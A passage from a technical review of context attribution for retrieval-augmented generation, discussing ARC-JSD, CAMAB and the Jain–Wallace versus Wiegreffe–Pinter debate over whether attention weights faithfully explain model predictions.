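All the methods so far follow the probability of one answer, or the model's preference between two. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, instead compare everything the model might have written next. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time. At each token of the original answer, it takes the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary with the full context, P, and without the sentence, P′, and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

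JSD(P, P′) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(P′ ‖ M), with M = ½ · (P + P′)

KL(P ‖ M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under P of log(P/M). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. For each sentence, ARC-JSD adds up the divergences over the answer's tokens, then ranks the sentences by their totals.

The upper limit prevents one very unlikely token from dominating the score, as it can when probabilities enter through a plain logarithm. However, the divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether removing a passage made an answer more or less likely. Suppose the model in the bridge example considers only "1932" and "1941". The divergence is then 0.33 for B and about 0.0003 for both A and C, although removing A made "1932" less likely and removing C made it more likely. The user has to check the probabilities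 to tell a supporting passage from a competing one.

ARC-JSD needs one run per sentence, like any leave-one-out method, and doesn't fit a surrogate. Whether it uses less compute than ContextCite depends on the length of the text. Li and colleagues put the break-even point at 32 sentences when ContextCite uses 32 runs and at 256 sentences when it uses 256. Their compute formula squares the number of runs and leaves out the length of the context, which cannot be right. ContextCite's runs include only about half of the sentences on average, so 32 of them use about as much compute as 16 full-length runs. The break-even points should be nearer 16 and 128 sentences. The claimed speedup of up to three times is therefore plausible on short texts against ContextCite with 256 runs, but on a long document ContextCite with 32 runs uses less compute.

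### Models behind an interface

Customers who pay per query have a particular reason to keep the number of runs low. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose each subset based on earlier results instead of drawing all of them at random. Bandit methods, named after an old term for a slot machine, were developed for the gambler's problem of dividing a limited number of attempts between options that look good and options that haven't been tried enough.

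The method, CAMAB, assumes a linear formula like ContextCite's, but its formula predicts the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For each sentence, CAMAB keeps an estimated weight and a measure of uncertainty. In every round, it randomly draws a plausible weight for each sentence, sends the model only the sentences whose drawn weight is positive, and updates its estimates with the result. It almost always includes sentences that clearly help, and it learns about sentences with uncertain weights by including them in some rounds and leaving them out of others. When the budget runs out, the estimated weights become the scores.

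Pan and colleagues compared CAMAB with ContextCite and with SHAP, an older method that estimates what each part of an input contributes on average across many subsets. With 40 queries per question on HotpotQA and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the sentence each method ranked highest lowered the average log-probability by 0.52 for CAMAB, 0.48 for SHAP and 0.43 for ContextCite. ContextCite may have done worse partly because it was fitted to a different quantity from the one the test measured. CAMAB's lead over SHAP was largest with 20 queries and had nearly disappeared with 60. Pan and colleagues report that CAMAB saves up to 30% of the queries overall, but acknowledge that its search can settle too early on a wrong set of sentences.

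Reducing the number of runs this way is pointless for short inputs. The medical cases in Hong and colleagues' study had about eight sentences, so blocking each one took only nine runs. When they used ContextCite to choose the sentence instead, accuracy on the questions with distractors was within one point of that from blocking each sentence for two models, but the whole procedure needed 3.3 times as many runs. With CAMAB, which used 40 queries, accuracy was at least two points lower.

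CAMAB needs the probability of a fixed answer, which an interface may not provide even if it returns log-probabilities. Some interfaces report them only for the tokens the model has just written. Without passage B, the model might write "1941", and the log-probability of "1932" would not appear. If the interface also lists the most likely alternatives at each position, CAMAB can get the probability of a one-token answer, as long as "1932" is still among them.

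## Replacing the attention weights of a trained model

A researcher can delete a passage from the text, or keep the text and change the attention weights, and then check whether the model's output changes. Jain and Wallace (2019) did both in *Attention is not Explanation*, which started the dispute over whether attention explains a model's output. Researchers at the time often printed attention heatmaps and claimed that attention made their models interpretable. Wallace had made such a claim in an earlier paper. As far as he and Jain knew, nobody had formally tested the underlying assumption that the words with high weights are responsible for the output.

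"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how important each word is. A different set of weights should also produce a different prediction, because otherwise those weights would be just as plausible an explanation as the originals.

### Models with a single layer of attention

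The models were much simpler than today's language models. Most of the experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. For each word it produces a vector called a hidden state, which can hold information from anywhere in the text. One attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the output layer makes a prediction from the weighted sum:

h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t, ŷ = σ(θ · h_α)

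Here α_t is the weight on word t, h_t is its hidden state, θ is a set of learned parameters, and σ turns the score into a probability. Each word has one weight, so there are no heads or layers to combine. Jain and Wallace computed the weights with an older "additive" formula and with the scaled dot product that transformers use, and got generally comparable results.

The experiments covered three types of task. In seven classification datasets, the model chose between two labels, for example whether an IMDB film review was positive or negative, or whether a hospital discharge summary described a patient with diabetes. In the question-answering tasks, the model found a missing name in a CNN news article or answered questions about short artificial stories from the bAbI benchmark. In the inference task, SNLI, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does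 neither. Question answering is the closest of these to RAG, since the attention depends on a question and the answer is in the text, although none of the models generated text.

### Correlation with gradients and leave-one-word-out effects

To measure a word's importance directly, Jain and Wallace deleted it, ran the model again, and calculated the total variation distance between the two outputs:

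TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ · Σ_y |ŷ₁(y) − ŷ₂(y)|

With two possible outputs, this distance is the size of the change in either one's probability. If the only possible outputs in the bridge example are "1932" and "1941", removing passage B lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.80 to 0.05, so the distance is 0.75. Like the divergence in ARC-JSD, the distance doesn't show whether a word made the prediction more or less likely.

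They also used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input. They computed these with the attention weights held fixed, so each gradient showed the effect of changing a word while its attention stayed the same as in the heatmap.

They then compared the rankings of the words using Kendall's τ. This statistic looks at every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

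τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the bridge example, the summed attention weights rank the passages A, B, C, and the leave-one-passage-out effects rank them B, A, C. The rankings agree on the order of two pairs of passages and disagree on one, so τ is 0.33.

The table gives the mean τ for five of the datasets. Where it shows a range, the two labels had different means.

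| Dataset | Average length in tokens | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | BiLSTM, attention and gradients | Averaging encoder, attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 179 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 2,188 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| CNN question answering | 761 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
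| bAbI 2 (two supporting facts) | 67 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

For the BiLSTM, the agreement is real but weak. On CNN articles, the correlation with leave-one-out effects averaged only 0.16, but it was statistically significant 95% of the time because a long article contains enough words to make even a weak correlation significant. The figure of 0.11 for bAbI 2 is weaker evidence than the others because the model answered only 48% of those questions correctly, so it may not have learned to find the relevant facts.

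Gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed with each other more than either did with attention. The average gap in τ was more than 0.2, except on SNLI.

### Why attention fits the averaging encoder better

The last column of the table comes from a much simpler model, which Jain and Wallace call the average encoder. It computes each word's hidden state from that word alone and ignores word order. Its attention agreed far better with the gradients than the BiLSTM's did, and its agreement with leave-one-out effects was about 0.375 higher, averaged over the datasets.

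The arithmetic of this model makes the agreement unsurprising. Let u_t = θ · h_t be the score that word t would produce alone, and let s be the score of the whole text, the weighted average of the u's. Deleting word t removes its term, and the softmax scales up the remaining weights to add up to 1 again. The score therefore falls by

α_t / (1 − α_t) · (u_t − s)

The first factor grows with the attention weight. The second is the difference between the word's score and the whole text's score, so a word with a high weight has little effect only if those two scores are close. When the weights stay fixed, the gradient also contains α_t as a factor, so some of the agreement in the table follows from how the measure is defined.

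No such formula holds for a BiLSTM, because deleting one word can change the hidden states and weights of all the others. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing of information between words explained the weak correlations. The model gives a weight to a hidden state that may contain information from the whole text, but the heatmap shows that weight on a single word.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) provide evidence for this in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* They repeated the leave-one-out comparison on IMDB with a BiLSTM and got a mean τ of 0.31, nearly identical to the original result. When they removed hidden states instead of words, τ rose to 0.79. The attention weights were a fairly good guide to the importance of hidden states but a poor guide to the importance of words.

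The same explanation doesn't work for the small transformer they also tested, which had two layers with one head each. On IMDB, the τ between its attention weights and leave-one-out effects was 0.20 for words and 0.10 for hidden states. Agreement with gradients was much higher, at 0.67 for words and 0.76 for hidden states. This transformer was tiny, but it is the kind of model that RAG systems use, and its attention matched the gradients well while predicting the effect of removal badly.

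The averaging encoder, which avoids the mixing altogether, classified texts about as well as the BiLSTM but was markedly worse at question answering. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) reports that a similar model without context answered 42% of the simplest bAbI questions correctly, compared with 99% for a recurrent one. A model without context cannot connect a person with the place where that person went, because it processes every word separately.

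### How much a low τ proves

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that unimportant words may add noise to τ. Most words in a film review have almost no effect on the prediction, so their order is close to arbitrary, yet a disagreement about the order of two such words lowers τ as much as one involving the decisive word. In the bridge example, ranking the passages by mean attention per token gives B, C, A. This differs from the leave-one-passage-out ranking only in the order of A and C, whose effects are negligible. But τ is 0.33, the same as for the ranking that wrongly put A first.

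They replied that noise should have lowered the other correlations just as much, but gradients still agreed with leave-one-out effects, and the averaging encoder's attention still agreed with both. This is a good argument that noise is not the whole explanation, though it could still be a large part. Mohankumar and colleagues, who call τ misleading because of this noise, used Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the words with large values. For an ordinary LSTM on IMDB, they found a correlation of 0.80 between attention and gradients, whereas Jain and Wallace's τ was 0.37. On CNN articles, the figures were 0.58 and 0.20. On bAbI 2, the Pearson correlation was only 0.16, so the choice of statistic does not explain the disagreement there. The two studies' models were not identical, but the gap on IMDB is still large enough to matter.

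Jain and Wallace also cautioned that neither gradients nor leave-one-out effects are a ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, took this further by comparing attention with five newer methods for scoring words, none of which was plain leave-one-out. With a BiLSTM on IMDB, the five methods agreed with one another at τ between 0.56 and 0.94, but with attention at only 0.20 to 0.25. With DistilBERT, a small transformer, the five agreed with one another at only 0.07 to 0.14, excluding two pairs of closely related methods. This was less than most of them agreed with attention. In one example, the average τ was 0.01 even though most of the heatmaps highlighted the same word.

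Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods. They recommended that people check whether explanations fit human intuition, but this would test plausibility rather than faithfulness. Their criticism applies less to leave-one-out effects when the question is about reliance, because the effect of removal is then what attention should predict, rather than another explanation to compare it with. The bigger problem with applying Jain and Wallace's result to RAG is that they removed single words. Deleting "waste" from "what a waste of time" leaves a phrase that may still sound negative, while deleting a whole passage removes all of its clues at once.

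### Shuffling the weights

The remaining experiments change only the attention weights and keep the text and hidden states fixed. In the simplest one, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the model's weights among the words of a text and recomputed the prediction. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median total variation distance from the original output.

In many texts where the model had concentrated its attention on one word, shuffling the weights hardly changed the prediction, even though a weight of 0.8, for example, would usually move to an irrelevant word. The model gave one negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the median change after shuffling was 0.006.

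Replacing the attention weights can leave the prediction almost unchanged when the hidden states are nearly interchangeable. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6. Suppose each hidden state in the review would produce a score between −4.8 and −4.4 by itself. The model's score is a weighted average of these scores, so it stays in that range whatever the weights are, and the probability stays between 0.008 and 0.012.

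Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden states of ordinary LSTMs are similar to one another. They measured conicity, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states and their mean, which is 1 when they all point in the same direction. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, far above the values for random vectors. They then trained LSTMs with a penalty for similar hidden states. Conicity fell by 71% to 93%, accuracy stayed roughly the same on most datasets, and shuffling the attention weights now changed the output substantially. How much attention weights affect the output therefore depends on the vectors they combine.

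Shuffling the weights did change the output of some models. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) points out that the CNN question-answering model was hard to manipulate in this way. Wiegreffe and Pinter think other models were easier to manipulate partly because of their tasks, since a model that has to produce only one number from 179 words can reach it through many combinations of weights. A RAG system, which has to produce a particular name or date, is more like the CNN model.

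### Searching for adversarial weights

Random shuffling may miss some alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial attention distributions, which are sets of weights that differ as much as possible from the model's own but leave the output nearly unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ARC-JSD applies to a model's output probabilities. The divergence has a maximum of about 0.69, reached when no word has any weight in both sets. In a two-word text with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping the weights gives a divergence of 0.37.

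The search looks for k alternatives α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ at once. With α̂ for the original weights, it maximises

f = Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + 1/(k(k−1)) · Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD( ŷ(α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(α̂) ) ≤ ε for every i

The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the original, and the second pushes them away from one another, so that the search doesn't find the same alternative k times. The limit ε on the change in output was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes spread over many possible answers can add up to a large distance. In practice, Jain and Wallace used gradient-based optimisation with a penalty for exceeding the limit. The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would reward violations; it should be subtracted. For each text, they reported the largest divergence among the alternatives that stayed within the limit.

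For many texts, the search found alternative weights whose difference from the originals was close to the 0.69 maximum. Concentrated weights tended to be harder to replace than evenly spread ones, but only weakly. In the film review, the model's original attention highlighted "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". The search moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that highlights either one is misleading.

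However, the example doesn't show that "waste" was unimportant. A BiLSTM can carry information from "waste" into the hidden state at "was", so the output layer could have obtained it from either position. Deleting the word from the review would remove that information from both. Moving the attention tests whether the model needed to read from a particular position, not whether it relied on the word there.

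The limit of 0.01 is also much less strict for confident predictions. When the original probability is 0.01, the search may use any weights that keep it below 0.02, so the score can rise from −4.6 to −3.9 or fall by any amount. If the original probability were 0.50, the score could move by only 0.04 in either direction. Some of the most striking alternative weights may therefore exist because the original prediction was already confident.

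An example from bAbI is closer to a RAG system with two similar passages. The story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the model attended to the garden that Sandra went to. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that the adversarial weights selected another occurrence of the correct word, which must be the one in John's sentence. The output changed by 0.003. The model can get the word "garden" from either sentence, but only the sentence about Sandra supports the answer.

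### The Diabetes exception

Jain and Wallace found one clear case in which the weights behaved as an explanation should. When the model classed a patient as diabetic from a discharge summary, shuffling the weights changed the prediction greatly, and the search rarely found very different weights that preserved it. When the model classed a patient as not diabetic, the search found such weights easily. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words almost always indicate diabetes, so the prediction drops if the model doesn't attend to them, and that when those words are absent there is nothing in particular to attend to.

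Their correlation test largely missed this. The mean τ between attention and leave-one-out effects was 0.38 for the summaries classed as diabetic and 0.44 for the others, the reverse of what the shuffling results would suggest. These summaries average 1,858 tokens, which make about 1.7 million pairs. If five words determine the classification, only about half a percent of the pairs involve any of them, so τ would barely change even if attention ranked all five correctly.

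The bridge question is more like the diabetic cases than the film reviews, because its answer depends on one date in one passage. That is a reason to expect attention to be more informative in RAG than it was on average in Jain and Wallace's experiments, at least when no other passage contains the same date.

### Weights that the model might never produce

The adversarial search sets attention weights directly, whereas a working model's attention layer computes them from the hidden states and might never produce the weights that the search found. Jain and Wallace conceded that such weights may be unlikely given the layer's learned parameters. They also conceded that a prediction can have several valid explanations, in which case an alternative heatmap doesn't refute the original. They would still want a model to highlight all of those explanations, but accepted that one sufficient explanation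 might satisfy others.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation test convincing but criticized the replaced weights. They argued that alternative weights should count only if a trained model can produce them. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would assign them all.

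## Training whole models to attend elsewhere

If alternative weights should count only when a trained model produces them, the next step is to train one. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this later in 2019 and reported it, with three other experiments, in *Attention is not not Explanation*. As the double negative suggests, they argue that Jain and Wallace failed to disprove that attention can explain a model's output, but they don't claim to have proved that it does. They used the same kind of model, a BiLSTM with one layer of attention, on six of the classification datasets and left question answering, the task closest to RAG, to future work.

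### Two objections to swapped weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that a model learns the parameters of its attention layer together with those of the layers before and after it, so they all come to depend on one another. Replacing the attention weights with others removes the reason for treating attention as a possible explanation, which is that the model learned to attend to those words.

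Two results support this claim of mutual dependence. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a BiLSTM from scratch with equal attention weights on all words, and its F1 score on IMDB reviews was 2.3 points (out of 100) below normal. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found.) Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trained a nearly identical model in the normal way and then made the weights equal, and its F1 fell by 10.0 points. On the Anemia dataset, the losses were 3.9 and 21.6 points, respectively. The other layers can evidently adapt to equal weights during training, but they work much worse when equal weights replace the ones they were trained with.

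The objection doesn't rule out every intervention on attention. Attention knockout also imposes weights that the model would never compute, but it is a sound test of reliance because it shows what happens when nothing from passage B can reach the answer. Jain and Wallace's swaps also show how little some predictions depend on where the output layer reads. But because the model made its original prediction by reading from the original positions, the swaps don't show that the new weights explain that prediction as well as the original weights do.

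The other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Attention provides *an* explanation, in Wiegreffe and Pinter's words, not *the* explanation, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first. This is logically correct, and it suits RAG, where two passages may each be enough to produce an answer. But it applies equally to any weights a model computes, so it gives no reason to believe a particular heatmap. In the bridge example, the summed weights put passage A first, and a developer could defend that heatmap as "an explanation" too, although removing A hardly changed the probability of "1932".

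*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the argument to defend a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and presents its attention to sentences as an explanation. It also separately checks how the prediction changes when the sentences with the most attention are removed. Unlike the argument alone, this check bears on whether the model relied on those sentences.

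### Equal weights and random seeds

In slides for a conference talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter listed three requirements for attention to be a faithful explanation. The model should need attention to perform well, the attention weights should be hard to manipulate, and they should still be useful outside the model that produced them. The four experiments test these requirements.

The model with equal weights tests the first. The table gives F1 for this model and the normal one, along with results for the adversary described below.

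| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | F1, trained adversary | Adversary's average divergence from the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested | |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | not tested | |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |

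On AG News, learning where to attend raised the score by only 0.004 over equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news datasets, but kept SST as a borderline case. If equal weights work as well as learned ones, the fact that the learned ones are easy to replace is little evidence about attention in tasks that need it. On Diabetes, where a few words determine the classification, equal weights lowered the score by 0.069.

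A RAG system as a whole passes this test, since a passage can reach the answer only through attention, but it may not need every pattern that appears in a heatmap. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) reviews mathematical work on small transformers. Some learned the topics of texts almost as well as possible with uniform attention. Others learned an artificial language of matching brackets, and a layer's attention pattern could be nearly random without much loss of accuracy. Ordinary training, with no adversary, led to very different solutions to the bracket task.

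The second experiment measures how much attention weights vary when only the random seed changes, the number that determines a model's starting parameter values. Without this baseline, a reader can't tell whether a large difference between two sets of weights is unusual. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model with eight seeds. On SST, the weights stayed surprisingly similar. On Diabetes, changing the seed produced quite different weights for the summaries of patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace's search had easily found alternative weights for these same summaries, so the search's success there is less impressive than it seemed.

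### An adversary trained on a whole dataset

For the main experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter took a trained base model, b, and trained a second model, a, to make the same predictions with different attention. For each text, the training minimises

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term is the total variation distance between the two models' outputs. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their attention weights, which is subtracted so that training favors a large divergence. The setting λ controls how much the output may change in exchange for different attention. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, but here a single set of parameters has to produce them for all texts, including test texts not seen in training.

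The adversary succeeded on all four remaining datasets. For each one, the table reports the setting with the best F1 among those whose attention differed from the base model's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.4, which is more than half the maximum possible. F1 stayed within 0.008 of the base model's, and the output probabilities changed by 0.014 to 0.036 on average.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's full results are even more favourable to Jain and Wallace on film reviews. With a higher λ, the IMDB adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905. At 0.691, close to the maximum, F1 was still 0.888. On Diabetes, however, a divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690, and for the summaries with diabetes the predictions began to worsen early as divergence rose. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to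 manipulate. They dispute how easy it is, because Jain and Wallace's separate searches found greater differences in attention with less effect on the predictions. In one film review, the separate search put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread it over several.

The experiment therefore removes the objection that no real model would attend so differently. It doesn't show whether the base model's heatmap is wrong, because the adversary is a different model and may work differently. Suppose two models both answer "1932" in the bridge example, one by reading passage B and the other from prior knowledge. Their attention could differ greatly, and each heatmap could be right about its own model. Or both might rely on B, but one might get the date from a later token whose representation already contained it. Then at least one heatmap would highlight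 the wrong place. Removing B from each model's input would distinguish these cases. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not run the corresponding test of deleting words from the reviews to see whether both models' predictions changed in the same way.

### Guiding a word-level model with the weights

In the remaining experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights are useful to another model. They built a simple classifier that processes each word without information about its neighbours and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. They trained and tested it with weights from several sources, including those of the adversary trained with λ = 0.001.

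| Origin of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The classifier did better with the base model's weights than with weights it learned itself, which is good evidence that the base model's weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights worked worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB. Anemia is the exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases in the data and the small number of telling words in them, which make useful weights hard to replace. They add that the Anemia adversary diverged less from its base model, by about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 for the others. That difference seems too small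 to explain much by itself. Equal weights already scored 0.873 on Anemia, so the word-level classifier probably depended less on good weights there.

The IMDB adversary had an F1 of 0.905, but the word-level classifier guided by its weights reached only 0.700. The adversary must have found information in the hidden states that the words at those positions lack. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020), a short summary for a general audience, illustrates how this can happen. The vector at the word "movie" may come 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". A model can increase that second share and attend to "movie" while using "good". The IMDB adversary thus works normally, but its heatmap over words is probably misleading, which nobody could tell from its accuracy.

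The guide experiment, however, has a basic limitation as a test of reliance. It shows that the base model attends to words that are useful for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe this as a kind of importance that doesn't depend on the model, whereas reliance does. Weights on the date in passage B would guide any simple classifier to the right year, even if the model that produced them had remembered the year instead of getting it from the passage. In the terms used for citations, the experiment is closer to corroborative attribution than to contributive attribution. The same applies to Izacard and Grave's finding that attention scores select passages a model can answer from.

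### Accepting the leave-one-out result

Wiegreffe and Pinter did not contest the other half of Jain and Wallace's case, the experiments on correlation. They called these experiments "convincing" and did not repeat them. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues report in their 2022 survey of the dispute, *Is Attention Explanation?*, that Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed with the correlation finding and its experimental design and objected only to Jain and Wallace's second finding.

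For RAG, this concession matters more than the disagreement. The leave-one-out comparison is the only experiment in the two papers that removes text from the input. The others change the weights, retrain the model or measure the response to tiny changes in a word. Removing a passage is the same operation as leaving out a word, applied to more text. A developer who cites *Attention is not not Explanation* to prove that a heatmap identifies the source of an answer is therefore citing a paper that accepts the most relevant evidence against that claim.

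The concession doesn't cure the weaknesses of Kendall's τ, however, and neither side tested the removal of whole passages.

### Making attention harder to replace

Tutek and Šnajder took a more practical approach and tried to change the models until their attention could serve as an explanation. They suspected that a classifier has no reason to keep information about each word at that word's position, since it only has to get the label right. One of their remedies adds a penalty to the training:

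(δ / T) · Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

Here e_t is the BiLSTM's input vector for word t, h_t is the hidden state at that position, T is the number of words, and δ sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps h_t close to e_t. Another remedy is to train the model to predict randomly masked words as well as classify the text.

On IMDB, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points for the ordinary model and by 43.3 points for the model trained with the penalty. With the original weights, the penalty lowered F1 only from 88.3 to 87.1. The ordinary model's hidden states were nearly interchangeable, like those Mohankumar and colleagues measured, and the penalty moves the states of neutral words back towards favouring neither class.

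Training the IMDB model to fill in hidden words did not always help. It made the model more sensitive to shuffled attention weights with additive attention, but slightly less sensitive with dot-product attention. In preliminary tests with three BiLSTM layers, shuffling lowered the IMDB model's score by only 1.4 points without the penalty and by 21.3 points with it. Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive, but if depth generally makes the top layer's attention easier to replace, that is discouraging for using attention to explain language models with dozens of layers.

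They also trained adversaries against their models. Attending differently changed these adversaries' predictions more than it changed those of adversaries trained against ordinary models, except in one outlying result on Diabetes. But they drew few conclusions from this because they doubted the test. An adversary that has to copy the base model's mistakes may learn the same patterns and so end up with similar attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results are consistent with this. When they set λ to 0, so that the second model only imitated the first, the average divergence in attention was 0.04 to 0.10.

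A bigger problem is that Tutek and Šnajder's definition of faithful attention requires it to fall mostly on words that a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. They also did not check whether deleting the highlighted words had more effect in the new models. They showed that the output depends more on the weights and that the hidden states retain more information about their own words. Both changes would make a heatmap more trustworthy, but Tutek and Šnajder warn that the method is not foolproof. They also note that training can have the opposite effect, since Pruthi and colleagues (2020) have trained models whose attention hides what the models use.

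### Mutual information and the missing question-answering result

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, asked the narrower question of whether the attention layer gives its largest weights to the hidden states that are most informative about the output. They measured informativeness by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight, grouped the states of the same rank across a dataset, and estimated the mutual information between each group and the model's outputs. They then compared the order by attention weight with the order by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to the top ranks.

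Over all datasets and encoders, τ averaged 0.80 for additive attention but only 0.45 for the dot-product attention that transformers use. A BiLSTM with additive attention did best, at 0.92. Wen and colleagues also found that weights are poor indicators when they are close in value. This is a reason to be cautious about a large model's averaged scores, which differ by only 0.0002 per token between passages A and C in the bridge example.

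Wen and colleagues repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training on seven classification datasets. The adversaries kept their accuracy, with divergences from 0.19 to 0.66, and τ fell by at most 0.09. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that attention is robust. The result is also consistent with an adversary moving information to the positions it attends to. Its weights would then correctly show which hidden states its output layer uses, even if they mislead about which words mattered. The method can't distinguish these explanations because it links the output to hidden states but, as Wen and colleagues point out, leaves out the step from the input to those states. It also pools many texts, so a high τ doesn't guarantee that the heatmap for any one of them is right.

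Wen and colleagues also tried to extend the adversary to question answering and to inference between sentences, but they report that it did not produce different attention for these tasks. Attention may be harder to replace when the answer depends on a particular place in the text, as it does in RAG. Jain and Wallace's difficulty with CNN articles also suggests this. But Wen and colleagues give no figures, and training can fail for other reasons, such as an unsuitable λ. Their base models also answered only 74% and 57% of the questions correctly in two of the three question-answering datasets. The failure is therefore a hint at most, and it doesn't show whether a trained adversary can work on tasks like RAG.

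### What the two sides meant by an explanation

Part of the dispute is about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that some researchers mean a plausible account of a decision, not necessarily a faithful one. By that standard, a second heatmap doesn't count against the first, and the way to evaluate a heatmap is to ask people. Jain and Wallace used a stricter definition, based on how responsible each word is for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that under this definition it makes sense to require a single explanation or a few closely related ones. They say their own adversarial models should make researchers hesitate before treating attention as the one true account of a prediction. Reliance on a passage fits the stricter definition, so on this point the reply gives a RAG developer little reason to trust attention weights.

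Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to two assumptions. Jain and Wallace's experiment relies on the assumption that a model reasons in similar ways whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Under that assumption, two very different heatmaps for one decision would discredit the method. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them, and neither reliably holds in RAG. The two models that answer "1932", one from passage B and one from memory, violate the second. A single model violates the first if it copies the date for one wording of the question and recalls it for another.

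They propose grading faithfulness in two ways instead of giving an all-or-nothing verdict. One is by model and task, since a method might fail for some question-answering task and still be good enough for the sentiment of film reviews. The other is by region of the input, so that a user could trust the explanations of certain kinds of cases. The Diabetes data show why this is useful, since an average over patients with and without the disease would have described neither group.

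Not everyone accepts judging explanations by their degree of faithfulness. Tutek and Šnajder cite Rudin's view that if even a small fraction of a model's explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the others. How much this matters depends on the use. A developer who sorts thousands of answers for later inspection can tolerate some misleading heatmaps. An auditor with one disputed answer needs to know whether the heatmap for that answer is misleading, which can't be determined from a general grade for the method.

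There is also little evidence on whether attention shows which passages an answer relied on in RAG. Bibal and colleagues list 28 works that followed the original exchange, and only three of them include question answering. Lopardo and colleagues say that neither side had a solid theoretical basis. Four years after Bibal and colleagues' survey, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that the original studies mostly tested classifiers, not text-generating models.

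## Deleting the items with the highest weights

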